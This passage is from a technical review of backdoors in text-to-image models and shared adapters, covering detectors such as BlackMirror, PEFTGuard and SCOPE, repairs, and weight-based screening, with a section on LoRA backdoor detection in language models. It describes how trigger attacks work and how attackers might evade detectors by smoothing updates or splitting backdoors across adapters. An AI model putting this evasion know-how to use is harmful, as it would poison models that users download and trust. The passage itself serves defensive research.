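Here $\hat{\epsilon}_t(c)$ is the estimate for prompt $c$ at step $t$, and MSE is the mean squared difference. In a normal run the estimates change smoothly. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that an active backdoor causes a jump at certain steps, presumably because the backdoor diverts the image from its normal course.

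The auditor first measures the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of these differences over 500 clean prompts. The detector flags a new prompt if any monitored step exceeds

$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

The factor $k_t$ is smaller at steps where clean prompts vary more. A single factor for all steps would either miss backdoors at early steps or cause too many false alarms at later ones.

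The detector uses noise estimates that the network produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation for a service that is already generating the image. Wang, Gu and colleagues report an average of 8.3 steps per check. This figure probably describes prompts that the detector flags early, since it must monitor the whole window, 30 of the 50 steps, before it can clear a harmless prompt.

The strength of classifier-free guidance changes the size of the estimates, so detection became much worse when the clean baseline and the tested prompt used different strengths. Using a separate baseline for each strength solves this, which is manageable for a service with a few fixed options but awkward for hobbyists who adjust the strength from image to image.

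Wang, Gu and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. Training a backdoor to keep its noise estimates smooth made it harder to detect, but sharply reduced image quality for both triggered and clean prompts. A backdoor trained only on the late steps that the detector ignores never produced its target. These results are encouraging, but determined attackers are likely to try harder to evade the detector than its developers did.

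### Content that nobody requested

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the prompt and the generated images to detect backdoors. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a second model that can interpret images lists those in the picture. If the prompt mentions a dog on a bed and the picture shows a cat on a bed, the cat is new and the dog is missing.

Such a mismatch is weak evidence of a backdoor, because image models often add or omit things. BlackMirror therefore removes objects that matched, such as the bed, from the prompt and generates more images from the altered versions. It keeps the suspicious part of the prompt, so any trigger should remain. If the cat appears nearly every time, BlackMirror flags the prompt. It checks for unrequested styles and inserted patches in a similar way.

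BlackMirror's second stage reduces the share of clean prompts it wrongly flags from 93% to 15% on average. The full check takes about 25 seconds per prompt on two consumer graphics cards, so 10,000 prompts would take almost three days. UFID, an earlier method that also needs only images, takes about 24 seconds. It flags a prompt if slightly altered versions of it keep producing similar pictures, so it works best when a backdoor always produces the same image.

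### Results on personalisation backdoors

BlackMirror's tests include the new-token attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the made-up word "[V]" as the trigger. Backdoor Sentinel's tests include the existing-token attack on version 1.4. The table combines results from both papers, but its last column is not directly comparable with the two before it. The new-token figures are for a backdoor that turns a dog into a cat.

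| Detector | Access needed | New-token attack, detected | New-token attack, false positives | Existing-token attack, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Full | 62.9% | 66.7% | 53.1–59.1% |
| NaviT2I | Full | 92.0% | 8.2% | 52.7% |
| UFID | Images | 73.9% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| BlackMirror | Images | 95.7% | 0% | – |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Noise estimates | – | – | 74.9% |

NaviT2I detected the new-token attack well but barely beat guessing on the existing-token attack. Wang, Gu and colleagues explain that the existing-token backdoor disturbs the noise estimates mostly in the middle and later steps, while NaviT2I examines only the first step. A new-token vector probably influences the image from the start. T2IShield failed to detect either attack effectively, and flagged clean prompts slightly more often than prompts with the new-token trigger.

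Backdoor Sentinel was the most accurate detector against the existing-token attack, but its accuracy was a modest 74.9%. Half the prompts contained the trigger, so accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean prompts that pass. An accuracy of about 75% could mean that the detector caught 75% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 25% of clean ones, or that it caught 50% of triggered prompts with no false alarms. Wang, Gu and colleagues do not report which. On SDXL, accuracy fell to 67.7%. Against the four attacks that did not use personalisation, it averaged 88.9% on version 1.4.

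BlackMirror's 0% false positive rate is based on very few prompts. Li, Xu and colleagues describe 200 prompts for each pair of objects, but their percentages are consistent with 23 successful triggers and 27 clean prompts. With no false alarms in 27 prompts, the true rate could still be around 10%. The result also depends on a threshold of 0.999 for how consistently the unrequested object must appear. At 0.99, the false positive rate on the same prompts was 18.5%. With a second pair of objects, where a backpack became a clock, BlackMirror detected 90% of triggers and wrongly flagged 13.3% of clean prompts.

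A much simpler method did equally well on that second pair. It used CLIP to measure how well each picture fitted its prompt and flagged poor matches. It caught every trigger, with a false positive rate of 12%. On the first pair it caught 96%, with a false positive rate of 28%. Replacing a whole object is a conspicuous change, so these tests provide little evidence about subtler targets such as a logo on a shirt. On the other backdoors, BlackMirror detected an average of 95.4%, with a false positive rate of 17.3%.

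Some comparisons between detectors are hard to trust. Li, Li and colleagues report 97.0% accuracy for T2IShield's second test against BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Wang, Gu and colleagues report about 51% for the same test, attack and base model. The two papers may have used different BadT2I targets.

When triggers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is fairly low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger. At NaviT2I's rates for the new-token attack, the detector would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 815 harmless prompts, so roughly one alarm in 90 would be genuine.

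None of these four studies tested a backdoor in an adapter, such as MasqLoRA or PoisonLoRA. MasqLoRA's alias may leave few traces in the denoising network, because it works in the text encoder. BlackMirror could still detect the mismatch between the prompt and the picture. A backdoor activated by a pair of adapters would be harder for NaviT2I to detect, since the prompt has no trigger word to mask.

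### Why an honest identifier can look like a trigger

People load personalised weights to use the identifier, and a good identifier behaves much like a trigger. It makes the model draw one particular thing in almost any prompt that contains it, and masking it changes the image greatly. With Textual Inversion, it often also overrides the rest of the prompt.

In *BackdoorDM*, Lin and colleagues measured how much backdoors crowd out the rest of a prompt. They planted backdoors that turned a dog into a cat, then used GPT-4o to check whether the images still showed everything else in the prompt. Only 30% of the other content survived with the new-token attack, compared with 60% with the existing-token attack and 85% with EvilEdit. The new-token attack is ordinary Textual Inversion with the wrong pictures, so an embedding trained without malicious intent would probably have a similar effect.

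The same experiment gives a second estimate of how well personalisation attacks work. The new-token attack succeeded in 88.7% of images and the existing-token attack in 51.3%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the new-token attack had succeeded in 99.3%. With a stricter image classifier, the rates in the newer experiment fell to 76.3% and 43.3%. The new-token attack was more successful in both studies, but near-perfect success does not seem to carry over to more varied prompts.

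Whether BlackMirror raises a false alarm on a benign personalised model would depend on how the user writes the prompt. If the identifier is "[V] dog" and the picture shows a dog, the picture matches the prompt. But if a user types only "S\* on the beach", the model draws a dog every time, even though the prompt doesn't mention one. A benign style adapter has the same problem when its identifier does not name the style.

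The published false positive rates don't cover this situation. In Backdoor Sentinel's test of the existing-token attack, for instance, the clean prompts contained no identifier and did not mention dogs. A detector could therefore have scored well partly by recognising prompts about dogs.

The trigger in that test, "<dog-toy>", is also very close to an identifier an honest user might choose, since the target is a dog toy. The paper describes the attack as converting a dog into a toy, but someone teaching the model a favourite toy could use the same word and pictures. When the detector flags "<dog-toy>", it may only be detecting that the model has learned a new subject.

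A fairer test would include personalised models without backdoors, and prompts containing their identifiers. Detectors might also work better if their clean baselines contained the identifier that the publisher advertises. An unusual response to "sportswear" would then stand out against other pictures in the adapter's style. None of the four studies tried this, so it is unclear how many false alarms detectors would raise in everyday use.

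### Deleting a token or unloading an adapter

A detected backdoor is easiest to remove when the attacker's changes are still separate from the base model. If the attacker trained only a new token, the user can remove the backdoor completely by deleting that token's dictionary entry. If the same entry also provides the subject the user wanted, deleting it removes that subject too.

Unloading an adapter is also exact, because the original weights $W_0$ are intact, but it removes the advertised style or subject along with the backdoor.

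Users who need the adapter could reduce its strength, but this also weakens the style, and the tests on PoisonLoRA showed that it does not disable every backdoor.

### Changing what the trigger means

An existing-token backdoor has no separate part to delete, so one remedy is to edit the weights so that the trigger means something harmless. After detecting a backdoor, T2IShield locates the suspicious token by masking and then edits the model to give that token the same effect as an empty string.

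Lin and colleagues tested this repair on a backdoor that produces one fixed picture whenever the prompt contains "latte coffee". After the repair, the images no longer closely matched that picture, and the mean squared difference rose by 0.16 from 0.001. But the repair also considerably damaged the model's ordinary images, raising their FID from 29 to roughly 65 (higher is worse).

They also tried a defence that alters the prompt rather than the model, for example with synonyms, translation or random changes to letters, to try to break the trigger. It raised the difference by 0.08 and FID by 110. It might also fail against adapters such as MasqLoRA's, because phrases close to the trigger often activate the backdoor too.

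Lin and colleagues also tested these defences against object-replacement backdoors, the group that includes the personalisation attacks, and concluded that an effective defence still requires more work. Another method in the benchmark, TERD, detected triggers perfectly in three attacks. Those attacks hide the trigger in the starting noise of models that take no prompt, so the result has little bearing on personalised text-to-image models.

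### Retraining the model

Wang, Gu and colleagues repair a model by fine-tuning it further. They take one prompt that their detector has flagged and have a language model write 100 longer versions of it. Each version keeps the original wording, so each one contains the trigger even if nobody knows which words form it. The suspect model and a clean reference model then each generate an image for every version.

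Training minimises

$$\left\|\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_{ref,t},t,c)-\epsilon\right\|_2^2+\lambda\cos\left(\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_{ref,t},t,c),\,\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_{poison,t},t,c)\right)$$

Here $x_{ref,t}$ and $x_{poison,t}$ are the noisy versions of the two images, $c$ is a prompt with the trigger, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The first term trains the model to draw the clean picture in response to the trigger. The second term pushes the model's noise estimates for the two images apart, to disrupt the path that leads to the target. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found unusual jumps, and takes about three minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

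The table gives the results for the existing-token attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID compares ordinary images with those of a clean reference model. UCE is the concept-erasing method described earlier, and REFACT makes a similar edit in the text encoder.

| Repair | Attack success rate afterwards | FID, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 54.8 |
| UCE | 91.4% | 73.3 |
| REFACT | 81.7% | 54.8 |
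| Fine-tuning, first term only | 39.6% | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning, both terms, all steps | 23.8% | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuning, both terms, affected steps only | 2.0% | 35.1 |

Editing the trigger hardly helped here, but it worked against some other attacks. REFACT almost completely disabled a version of BadT2I triggered by an invisible character, with no loss of quality, and UCE did the same to a version triggered by a whole sentence, though its effect on quality is not given here. Against EvilEdit, UCE reduced the success rate from 46.8% to 0.6%, but FID for ordinary prompts rose from 36 to 112. The trigger was "beautiful dog", and making a meaningful phrase act like an empty string also removes its original meaning from the model.

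The full fine-tuning method reduced the personalisation backdoor's success rate to 2.0%, and on SDXL from 98.6% to 2.5%. This is by far the best repair of a personalisation backdoor in these studies. Training on all steps can also work if it goes on longer. Four times as much training reduced the success rate of the sentence-triggered version of BadT2I from 41.8% to 0.3%, but the quality of ordinary images declined.

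However, the repair may also have removed legitimate personalisation. The repaired model was trained to respond to "<dog-toy>" as the reference model does, and the reference model, plain Stable Diffusion 1.4, was never trained on that particular dog toy. If "<dog-toy>" had been a legitimate identifier, the procedure would have erased the user's subject. The improvement in FID fits this explanation, because FID improves when a model behaves more like the base model. Wang, Gu and colleagues did not test whether a separate, advertised subject survives the repair.

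The repair also depends on finding a triggered prompt. If a model had two backdoors and the detector found only one, the other would remain. Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures would not need a triggered prompt, but these studies give no evidence that it reliably removes a backdoor.

It is also uncertain whether a repair would last. Later personalisation can partly undo concept erasure, as described earlier, and might restore a repaired backdoor in the same way. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested their repair on BadT2I by repeating the trigger up to five times in one prompt, and the repair held in about 99.9% of images, but they did not personalise the model again.

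### When the adapter is already part of the model

The hardest case is a checkpoint into which somebody has merged several adapters. If the user still has the poisoned adapter and knows its strength $w$, subtracting $wBA$ from the merged weights removes it, apart from small rounding errors. But people who download a merged checkpoint usually have only the merged weights.

If they know the base model, they can recover the total change by subtracting $W_0$. This does not tell them which part of the change came from which adapter. For two rank-1 updates,

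$$b_1a_1+b_2a_2=(b_1+b_2)a_1+b_2(a_2-a_1)$$

The two sides are equal, but each splits the total into a different pair of updates. Infinitely many other splits are possible, so the sum alone is not enough to determine the original one. Later fine-tuning adds further changes, which makes the updates even harder to separate.

The safest remedy is to return to a trusted copy of the base model and load only adapters from known sources. This removes the backdoor completely but also discards any merged styles that are no longer available separately. Users who need to keep the merged checkpoint could inspect its weights for suspicious directions or, if they have found a prompt that triggers the backdoor, try the fine-tuning repair. That repair has been tested on complete models but not on merged adapters, so it is unclear how much of the wanted style would remain.

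## Can an adapter be checked before anyone uses it?

Removing a backdoor from a merged model is difficult, so it is better to catch a poisoned file before anyone loads it. Qiu and colleagues point out that moderators on sharing sites depend heavily on what the uploader supplies, such as the description, tags and sample images. A dishonest uploader can falsify all of these. The numbers in the file are harder to disguise because they have to contain the backdoor. An inspector with the file and a clean copy of the base model can compare the two without knowing the trigger.

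### Listing the added vocabulary

A new-token attack stores its link in a new dictionary entry, so the simplest comparison is to look for new entries. Anyone with a clean copy of the dictionary can find them, although Huang and colleagues doubted that victims could tell which entries are new.

If $V_0$ is the set of entries in the clean dictionary and $V$ is the set in the suspect one, the entries to test are

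$$V\setminus V_0$$

that is, everything in $V$ that is not in $V_0$. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 49,408 entries. If the suspect model has 49,409, the inspector has one entry to test, and 20 images would probably settle the matter. In Huang and colleagues' own example, the extra entry would be "beautiful car". It would stand out even before the test, because the original dictionary contains only words and fragments of words, never two-word phrases.

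The inspector should compare the vectors as well as the words, because someone who edits the model's files could in principle overwrite an existing entry's vector without changing the list of words. With 768 numbers per entry, this means comparing about 38 million numbers, which a computer can do in moments. The result is clear-cut only if the publisher didn't retrain the text encoder. Retraining may change many vectors slightly, so the inspector then has to look for unusually large changes.

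The check is useless against backdoors that add no entries, which include MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA as well as the existing-token attack.

### Looking for phrases that have moved

Lyu and colleagues, who developed MasqLoRA, suggest a check for backdoors triggered by ordinary words, which they call systematic semantic probing. The inspector measures how similar two phrases are in the base model, loads the adapter, and measures again. At the text encoder, the drop in similarity for an added word $w$ is

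$$D(w)=\cos\big(T_\theta(\text{“car”}),T_\theta(\text{“}w\text{ car”})\big)-\cos\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(\text{“car”}),T_{\theta+\Delta}(\text{“}w\text{ car”})\big)$$

where $T_\theta$ is the original text encoder and $T_{\theta+\Delta}$ is the encoder with the adapter loaded. In the two-vector example used earlier to explain MasqLoRA, "car" and "cool car" start with a similarity of 0.98. If the alias moves "cool car" from (0.98, 0.20) to (0, 1) and leaves "car" at (1, 0), the similarity falls to 0 and $D$ is 0.98. An honest adapter should cause only a slight drift.

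Lyu and colleagues argue that generating images for every possible prompt would take too much computation, and that attackers are likely to prefer common words to obscure symbols. They therefore recommend focusing on common words that might appear with the adapter's advertised subject. Testing these words at the text encoder requires no images. An inspector can test 10,000 adjectives with "car" by encoding 10,000 short phrases twice.

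They tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the poisoned adapter, similarity to the base model fell sharply at the word "cool", both in the text encoder and in the denoising network, while a clean adapter stayed close to the base model. They demonstrated this on only one attack, whose trigger they already knew, and they give no threshold, detection rate or false positive rate. Some clean adapters could also produce a large drop, such as one that changes the text encoder so that "vintage car" means one particular model of car.

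An attacker using MasqLoRA would find this check hard to avoid, because the probe measures the movement that creates the alias. Keeping the two car phrases close together would remove most of the alias and most of the attack's success.

Comparing similarities in the text encoder cannot detect PoisonLoRA, because it changes only the denoising network and leaves those similarities exactly the same. A measurement inside the denoising network might detect it, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this, and adding a logo to a shirt is a smaller change than replacing a car with a cat, so it may be harder to detect. A check that uses a list of common words would also probably miss a secret key.

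### Training a classifier on the weights

A classifier can check an adapter without anyone having to guess words. To build one, the developer collects many clean and poisoned adapters, labels them, and trains a second network to tell them apart by their weights.

Researchers have already used the weights of image adapters to identify other properties. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) uses them to detect adapters trained to produce child sexual abuse material. Avoiding image generation is especially important here because the test itself could produce the illegal material. The paper also cites earlier work that used adapter weights to find matching artistic styles. But these methods look for what an adapter mainly does, and a backdoor is probably harder to recognise because most of the training went into the advertised style or subject.

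Chen, Li and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a classifier from 2025, on their PoisonLoRA adapters. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. The poisoned adapters had the same target as in training in one test and a new target in the other. The table also shows how many clean adapters were wrongly flagged, which follows from the classifier's accuracy and detection rate.

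| Weight changes examined | Accuracy, known target | Clean adapters flagged | Accuracy, new target | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 50% | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0 of 50 |
| Keys only | 84% | 16 of 50 | 78% | 22 of 50 |
| Values only | 84% | 16 of 50 | 74% | 26 of 50 |
| Keys and values | 76% | 24 of 50 | 62% | 38 of 50 |
| All three | 82% | 18 of 50 | 68% | 32 of 50 |

The classifier classified every adapter as clean when it used the queries alone, but it detected all 50 poisoned adapters in every other version. This fits how cross-attention works, because the keys and values come from the prompt, which contains the trigger, while the queries come from the image. Oddly, keys and values together did worse than either alone, though some of that difference may be chance with so few adapters.

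In tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, the PEFTGuard classifier also caught every adapter with a target it was not trained on. Its accuracy fell only because it wrongly flagged more clean adapters. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that an attacker could probably evade PEFTGuard by choosing a new target. A different kind of attack might well evade it, but the tests covered only PoisonLoRA.

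### Why 84% accuracy is not enough

The 84% accuracy comes from a test in which half the adapters were poisoned. All 16 errors were false alarms among the 50 clean adapters, a false positive rate of 32%. On a real site, almost every upload is presumably clean, so false alarms would far outnumber correct detections, as with rare triggers in prompts.

If a share $\pi$ of uploads is poisoned, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, the probability that a flagged adapter is really poisoned is

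$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one upload in 1,000 is poisoned, though nobody knows the true figure. Out of 100,000 uploads, PEFTGuard would flag all 100 poisoned adapters and about 31,970 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 0.3% of its flags would be correct. At the 44% false-positive rate for new targets, only about 0.2% would be correct.

Runpod attributed 868,069 adapters a month to CivitAI. A site that screened that many would have to review about 278,000 flagged files a month. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be around 0.1%. A test on 50 clean adapters could not confirm a rate that low, because a single false alarm would be 2%.

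The classifier could still be useful as a first screen. It would clear about two-thirds of the clean uploads, and the flagged group would contain poisoned adapters at about three times the original rate. A site could then run a slower, more accurate check on that group. This screening only works if the classifier misses very few poisoned adapters. It caught all 50 in these tests, but with a sample that small, the true detection rate could be as low as about 93%.

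### Perfect scores on language models

Results for language-model adapters look much better. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) made no errors in distinguishing clean from poisoned adapters on three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B).

Their method examines the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$ of an adapter's update $BA$, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its directions. Many backdoors are simple rules, such as producing one fixed output whenever a certain string appears. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected such a rule to concentrate the update in a few directions. Two of their statistics measure this:

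$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\quad\text{with}\quad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

$E$ is the strongest direction's share of the total strength, and $H$, the entropy, is high when the strength is evenly spread. With singular values of 3, 2, 2 and 2, $E$ is 0.33 and $H$ is 1.37. With 6, 1, 1 and 1, $E$ rises to 0.67 and $H$ falls to 1.00. The other three statistics are the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, and the kurtosis of its entries, which is high when a few values are extreme. The detector calculates all five for each of four attention matrices in one layer, and a logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score for the adapter.

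For each of three language models, the detector was calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested on 50 new ones of each kind. It made no errors. But zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%. At that rate, if one upload in 1,000 were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the adapters it flagged would be poisoned.

The best single statistic for detecting a backdoor also differed between models (kurtosis for Llama, concentration for Qwen and entropy for Gemma), so each model needed its own calibration set. All the adapters in the main test had the same rank, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

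A second study shows that such a result may not hold on a larger model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how much the size of the weight changes varied between the parts of each adapter. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. On the version with 7 billion parameters, its AUROC was about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70.

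Random variation in training hid the effect of poisoning in the larger model. Poisoning shifted the statistic by only a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four times the standard deviation in the smaller model. Some of the larger model's poisoned adapters were trained on so few poisoned examples that their backdoors barely worked, which made the test harder. But the statistic also failed to detect backdoors that worked well. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, and the statistic's average value was the same as for clean adapters.

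The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold that worked at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A site could easily read the rank from the file and apply a separate threshold for each rank, but it would need enough clean and poisoned examples for every combination of rank and base model.

A behavioural test transferred better. Lelle added various phrases to the input and looked for any that changed the adapter's answers far more than the rest. The threshold from the smaller model correctly classified one clean and six poisoned adapters on the larger one. Like semantic probing, the test works only if the list of phrases comes reasonably close to the trigger.

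Neither study tested image adapters, so the perfect scores don't show that the same statistics would reveal a backdoor in a diffusion model. The statistics might also flag clean image adapters. These often teach a simple rule, such as drawing one particular dog for one identifier, so their updates may be just as concentrated as those of poisoned language-model adapters. A fair test would need many clean adapters for subjects and styles, trained at different ranks on different base models.

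### Asking about a named concept

An inspector can check whether an adapter has learned a particular concept, such as a certain person's face, instead of giving it a general score. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) introduced a method for this called PAIA, which compares how a shared personalised model and its base model remove noise. The inspector does not have to find a prompt that brings the concept out. This helps because uploaders may leave out or disguise the trigger words, and earlier methods needed hundreds of rounds of prompting and image checking.

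However, the inspector has to name the concept in advance. A site could check for everyone who has asked for protection, but it could not list every brand or web address an attacker might insert.

### Searching for the concept an adapter mainly encodes

SCOPE, which Qiu and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to find a concept that nobody has named. It relies on an adapter responding more strongly to some inputs than to others.

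The squared size of the adapter update's response to an input $z$ is $\sum_j\sigma_j^2(v_j^{\top}z)^2$, where the $\sigma_j$ are the update's singular values and the $v_j$ are the matching input directions. Suppose $\sigma_1=10$, $\sigma_2=2$ and the other singular values are zero. For an input of length 1, the squared size is 100 if the input points along $v_1$, 4 if it points along $v_2$, and 0 if it is at right angles to both. If training repeatedly paired a celebrity's name with photographs, the encoding of that name probably lies close to the input directions with the largest singular values.

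SCOPE takes the two strongest directions in each altered layer it examines and scores every token in a candidate prompt:

$$g=(v_1^{\top}\hat h)^2\,(v_2^{\top}\hat h)^2$$

Here $\hat h$ is the token's encoding, scaled to length 1. The score multiplies the two terms, so a token has to match both directions to score well. Terms of 0.4 and 0.4 give a score of 0.16, while terms of 0.8 and 0.01 give only 0.008.

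This calculation requires no images, because SCOPE examines only layers whose input depends on the prompt alone, namely those in the text encoder and the key and value matrices of cross-attention. SCOPE can therefore try a huge number of prompts. It assembles them from vocabulary words, words built from fragments, and common phrases, then repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones.

SCOPE generates images only for shortlisted prompts, using the same starting noise with and without the adapter. It discards prompts for which the adapter's images are less consistent with one another than the base model's. It then favours prompts whose adapter images resemble those from the rest of the shortlist and differ from the base model's. A human reviewer receives the selected prompt and its images.

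The winning prompts are often close to gibberish. The prompt for an adapter that depicts Brad Pitt contained run-together words that included "brad" and "pitt". The prompt for a watercolour style combined "watercolour" with phrases about forests. Their poor readability does not matter much, because the reviewer can see the concept in the images.

### How well SCOPE works

Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark of 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, 48 of them from public sites. The adapters depict real people, invented people, anime characters and art styles. They measured SCOPE's success by a discrepancy score, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images SCOPE found and the average vector of reference images. Lower scores are better, and in a separate test they counted a score of 0.3 or less as a match.

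On the main group of adapters, SCOPE's average discrepancy was 0.114 (lower is better). VisDiff, the best of the other methods that received no hint about the concept, scored 0.383, and DriftScope, Laria and colleagues' tool for finding changed words, scored 0.435. PEZ, which reconstructs a prompt from example images of the concept, scored 0.183, so SCOPE did better without any examples.

The search through the weights contributed more than the image comparison. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the search with random prompts, the discrepancy rose to 0.393. When they dropped the image comparison instead, it rose only to 0.130. Using the two weakest directions in place of the two strongest gave a discrepancy of 0.398, which is good evidence that the main concept is concentrated in the strongest directions.

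SCOPE was less accurate when the uploader had used a meaningless string as the identifier instead of the person's name:

| Concept | SD 1.5, readable identifier | SD 1.5, meaningless identifier | SDXL, readable identifier | SDXL, meaningless identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.078 | 0.224 | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| Invented people | 0.178 | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.358 |
| Anime characters | 0.123 | – | 0.173 | – |
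| Art styles | 0.264 | – | 0.249 | – |

A readable name evidently helps the search considerably. Without one, the average for invented people on SDXL was worse than the 0.3 threshold, so SCOPE must have missed some of them.

Qiu and colleagues also compared SCOPE with PAIA, which they rebuilt because its code was not public. They tested both methods on each adapter, once with the right concept and once with a wrong one. SCOPE was correct in 98.0% of tests and PAIA in 95.1%. These percentages are consistent with 102 tests per method, with two errors for SCOPE and five for PAIA, so the difference could easily be due to chance. All five of PAIA's errors were false alarms, out of 51 tests with wrong concepts. If that rate of about 10% held in practice, using PAIA to check an adapter against 100 unrelated concepts would produce about ten false matches.

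In another experiment, the adapter's creator tried to hide from SCOPE by spreading the update over many directions. This reduced the concentration of the singular values by 90%, but SCOPE still usually found the concept. Of the adapters that still worked, 4.0% evaded it, apparently one out of 25. The true rate could be as high as about 20%, and a creator who knew exactly which layers and directions SCOPE examines might evade it more often.

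Qiu and colleagues tested SCOPE only on separate adapters for the older type of denoising network, so it is unclear how well it works on merged adapters or newer models such as FLUX. SCOPE searches only for prompts made of standard English characters, which would exclude the lookalike letters used by MELT. Qiu and colleagues also do not report how long a search takes, which matters to a site with hundreds of thousands of uploads.

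### Would it find a rare second concept?

SCOPE looks for the one concept that an adapter mainly encodes, so it is suited to detecting a file labelled as a landscape style that actually depicts a real person. But a backdoored adapter's main concept matches its label. SCOPE could correctly report that a poisoned oil-painting adapter produces oil paintings and still miss the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues did not test it on any backdoored adapter.

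An adapter might have singular values of 10, 8 and 5, with the two strongest directions encoding the style and the third encoding the trigger. An input along the third direction produces a response of 25, a quarter as large as the strongest one, which may be enough to add a logo. But SCOPE examines only the first two directions, so a trigger that lies entirely along the third scores zero. Examining more directions would not necessarily help, because a trigger that matches only one of them still gets a low score when the terms are multiplied.

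A backdoor isn't always so well hidden. MasqLoRA has to change the text encoder substantially to turn "cool car" into an alias for "cat", so the trigger may well be among the leading directions there. SCOPE collects candidates separately from the text encoder and the denoising network, which makes "cool" more likely to reach the shortlist. Liu and Zhang's results are also somewhat encouraging, because the trigger was among the vocabulary entries to which their MasqLoRA adapters responded most strongly.

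But SCOPE's image comparison would then hinder the inspector, because it ranks prompts higher when their pictures resemble the others on the shortlist. If nine prompts produce cars and one produces a cat, the cat gets a low rank, even though it is the picture the inspector most needs to see. Removing the comparison would make SCOPE worse at its main task, raising the average discrepancy from 0.114 to 0.208.

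It might be better to show the reviewer the outliers as well as the winner. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that adapters with several strong concepts may need repeated or broader searches, and warn that an adapter isn't necessarily harmless just because the search finds no suspicious prompt. Even a broader search could miss a backdoor split between two adapters, as in *LoRango*, if it checks each adapter separately.

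## Can publishers use backdoors to prevent misuse?

Some researchers plant backdoors to stop users from harming other people, though an inspector who finds one in a shared file may assume it is there to harm the user. Once somebody has published personalised weights, strangers can run them on their own computers without a filter. A backdoor is part of the weights, so every copy includes it.

Two designs use backdoors to try to prevent misuse. In concept censorship, the publisher of a Textual Inversion embedding makes certain words unusable with it. In PersGuard, the publisher of a base model tries to stop people from personalising it on particular pictures.

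### Blocking words in a shared embedding

Wu and colleagues proposed concept censorship in 2023. In their main example, S\* is the embedding's identifier for the Eiffel Tower. An ordinary embedding responds to "a photo of S\* on fire" with a picture that could support a false rumour. The protected embedding produces a red teapot for the same prompt, but still produces the tower for "an artwork of S\*".

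The publisher trains the embedding with a two-part loss:

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,c_\theta(y(v))\big)\right\|_2^2\right]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t^{(i)},t,c_\theta(y(v)\oplus w_i)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The first part is the usual Textual Inversion loss, where $z_t$ is a noisy picture of the tower and $y(v)$ is a caption containing the identifier. In the second part, $w_i$ is one of $N$ blocked words, $\oplus$ adds it to the caption, and $z_t^{(i)}$ is a noisy picture of the teapot. The factor $\lambda$ balances the two parts.

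A single vector can produce both results because the text encoder's output for the identifier depends on the neighbouring words. The vector is trained to produce the teapot when the identifier appears with "fire" and the tower when it appears with "artwork". The blocked words keep their own embeddings, so the prompt "a house on fire" works as before.

Wu and colleagues tried the seemingly gentler approach of ignoring the blocked word and drawing the tower intact. It blocked only 67% of the unwanted images and made the embedding less responsive to other words too. They attribute this to the embedding learning to ignore the rest of the prompt.

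### How well the blocking works

*THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and tested it on four kinds of misuse. People judged whether images made from prompts with blocked words matched their prompts. The protection success rate is the share of images judged not to match. The table below gives the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the table, likeness is the CLIP similarity between ordinary images and pictures of the subject.

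| Blocked use | Protection rate, ordinary embedding | Protection rate, protected embedding | Likeness, ordinary embedding | Likeness, protected embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 25% | 98% | 0.812 | 0.813 |
| Sexual content | 47% | 97% | 0.850 | 0.796 |
| Illegal activity | 33% | 95% | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Shocking content | 14% | 100% | 0.822 | 0.811 |

The ordinary embeddings "blocked" up to 47% of images only because the model often failed to follow the prompt. The improvement is still large, and the harm to ordinary images is mostly small. On an older latent diffusion model, the protection rate was 99% to 100%.

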